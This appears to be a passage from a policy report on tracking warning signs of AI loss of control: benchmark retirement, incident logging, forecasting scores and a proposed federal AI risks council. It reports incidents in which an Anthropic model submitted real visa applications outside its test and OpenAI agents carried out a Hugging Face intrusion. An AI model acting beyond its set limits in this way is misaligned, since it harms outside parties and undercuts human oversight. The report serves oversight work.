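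Officials could retire a benchmark as saturated once models from two developers have scored within five points of expert level at two reviews in a row. MMLU would have met this rule not long after GPT-4's result in 2023. Officials could also retire any public test on which models score more than ten points higher than on a held-out version. Running the replacement alongside the old test for two quarters would let them link the two trends. The log should record each retirement, because the speed of saturation is also informative.

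A log of indications needs a rule for what to record. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) offers one for AI agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task or on human oversight. The definition excludes actions directed by an attacker, which would need a separate log.

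A log of indications should record the cause of each event, the date it happened, and the date the government learned of it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model had to complete a mock US government form. The mock form did not load, so the model went to the State Department's own site and submitted the real one. It submitted 20 unfinished visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic disclosed the episode in October. A log that counted applications would show 20 indications, though they might all have the same cause. The gap between the two dates was up to five months.

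The Loss of Control Observatory, which has British government funding, already keeps a public log of reported incidents. It recorded more than 300 in July 2026, almost double June's figure, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). The increase could reflect more incidents, more people using agents, or more attention after the mid-month Hugging Face disclosure. Dividing incidents by a measure of use, such as the number of agent sessions, would correct for any growth in use.

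A log that relied on reports from frontier developers would also miss some incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that researchers at the University of Toronto used publicly available models, running locally, to power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. No developer would be able to report an attack of that kind, so the log needs independent reports as well.

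Each indicator would have its own forecast, which needs a probability, a deadline and a named source for judging whether it came true. The intelligence agencies' warning in June had none of these, and its phrase "months away" could mean two months or twenty. Sarma and colleagues suggest forecast questions that resolve in six to 24 months.

Suppose two analysts forecast whether any model will score above 181 on Epoch AI's capabilities index by the end of May 2027, and one says 70% while the other says 20%. A standard way to score them is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if not), where lower is better. If a model does pass 181, the first analyst scores 0.09 and the second 0.64. One result is weak evidence, but a few dozen would show whose judgement deserves more weight.

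When the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023, both AI experts and people with strong forecasting records underestimated progress. By the second year the machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the strong general forecasters still expected too little progress.

Forecasts could also replace guesses about a sign's diagnostic value. In the ninth round of a recurring expert survey, held between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked for many of its forecasts under specific scenarios of AI progress. A list-keeper could similarly ask forecasters how likely a sign would be under each of the two scenarios being compared, which would give its likelihood ratio. Only the forecasts for the scenario that happens could be scored, so the other probability in each ratio would remain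 a judgement.

A single entry might then look like this, with an invented forecast:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Success of AI models against simulated company networks |
| Latest reading | Two OpenAI models beat AISI's hardest network in every completed run (December 2026) |
| Status | Saturated; retire now |
| Replacement | A network with active defenders |
| Forecast | 60% chance that a model beats the replacement in at least half its runs by 30 June 2027 |
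| Next review | 1 March 2027 |

This test went from no successes to complete success in one generation of models, so waiting for a second review would waste a quarter.

### Who would own the list

No government body has taken charge of a whole list, but the United States has assigned responsibility for one part, incident reporting. After the visa episode, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that it then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process. NIST, NSA and CISA published practices the next day that include notifying the government, but these are voluntary. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decided how, when and what to report.

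The most developed proposal for who would be responsible for the sets comes from Jen Easterly, who led the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025. Her article, published in the Oman Observer as *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), calls for a federal AI risks council that would meet weekly. Technical leaders from the frontier developers and top intelligence and security officials would together examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of open-weight and Chinese models.

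After each meeting the council would write a classified report on which scenarios looked most plausible, what supported or contradicted each one, what remained unknown and how to lower the risks. One senior White House official would receive the report and could order more government testing, start an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly argues that none of this needs a new agency or statute. CISA had already brought competing companies together to share threat information, but that effort lacked a regular schedule and the power to force decisions.

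The single accountable official is the proposal's best feature, because it addresses Wasil and colleagues' worry that a warning might reach a junior employee and stop there. The council's guiding question is riskier. Members would ask for the most dangerous plausible explanation of the signals, and Grabo warned that a service that always reports the worst case loses its credibility. Listing the evidence against each scenario would help, and so would indicators chosen beforehand, which the proposal does not include.

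A weekly meeting could also be too slow. OpenAI did not realise for several days that its agents were behind the Hugging Face intrusion. The agents' activity there lasted four and a half days, so it could have started and ended between two meetings.

| Possible owner | Could see | Could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly AI risks council | What companies bring to the table; secret intelligence on foreign developers | What companies withhold or have not noticed |
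| White House incident process | Incidents that developers report | AI's share of research; incidents that nobody recognised |
| Government testing bodies in the US and Britain | Abilities of models that developers submit, with safeguards off | Most internal use; foreign state projects |
| Frontier developers | Their own internal use, spending and unreleased models | Rivals' records; behaviour that a model hides from them |
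| Think tanks and independent evaluators | Released models, public statements, occasional privileged reviews | Most internal records; secret intelligence |

Developers are best placed to observe automated research, but they have a stake in what the figures show. Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. That is a reason to let company leaders give evidence to the council but not maintain the list or score its forecasts.

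In the United States, NIST's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, would be the natural body to maintain the sets. It has technical staff and relationships with developers, and the council's White House official could act on its findings. It would first need to take more of its own measurements. One respondent to the Institute for Security and Technology survey of national security experts described policymakers as having "no independent capacity for evaluation". In October, Senators Cantwell and Rounds urged the administration to set federal safety standards and require independent testing, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026). National testing bodies could share some of the work, since IFP already recommends that they collaborate on guidelines for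 automated research.

Secrecy would make it hard to check the work of whoever maintains the indicators. A White House official said that the federal framework for reviewing models before release was complete by 1 August, but *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the office of Rep. Lieu, noted that its wording had not been made public. The council's assessments would be classified. Publishing each retired indicator with its old forecasts would let outsiders judge the maintainer's record without exposing current intelligence.
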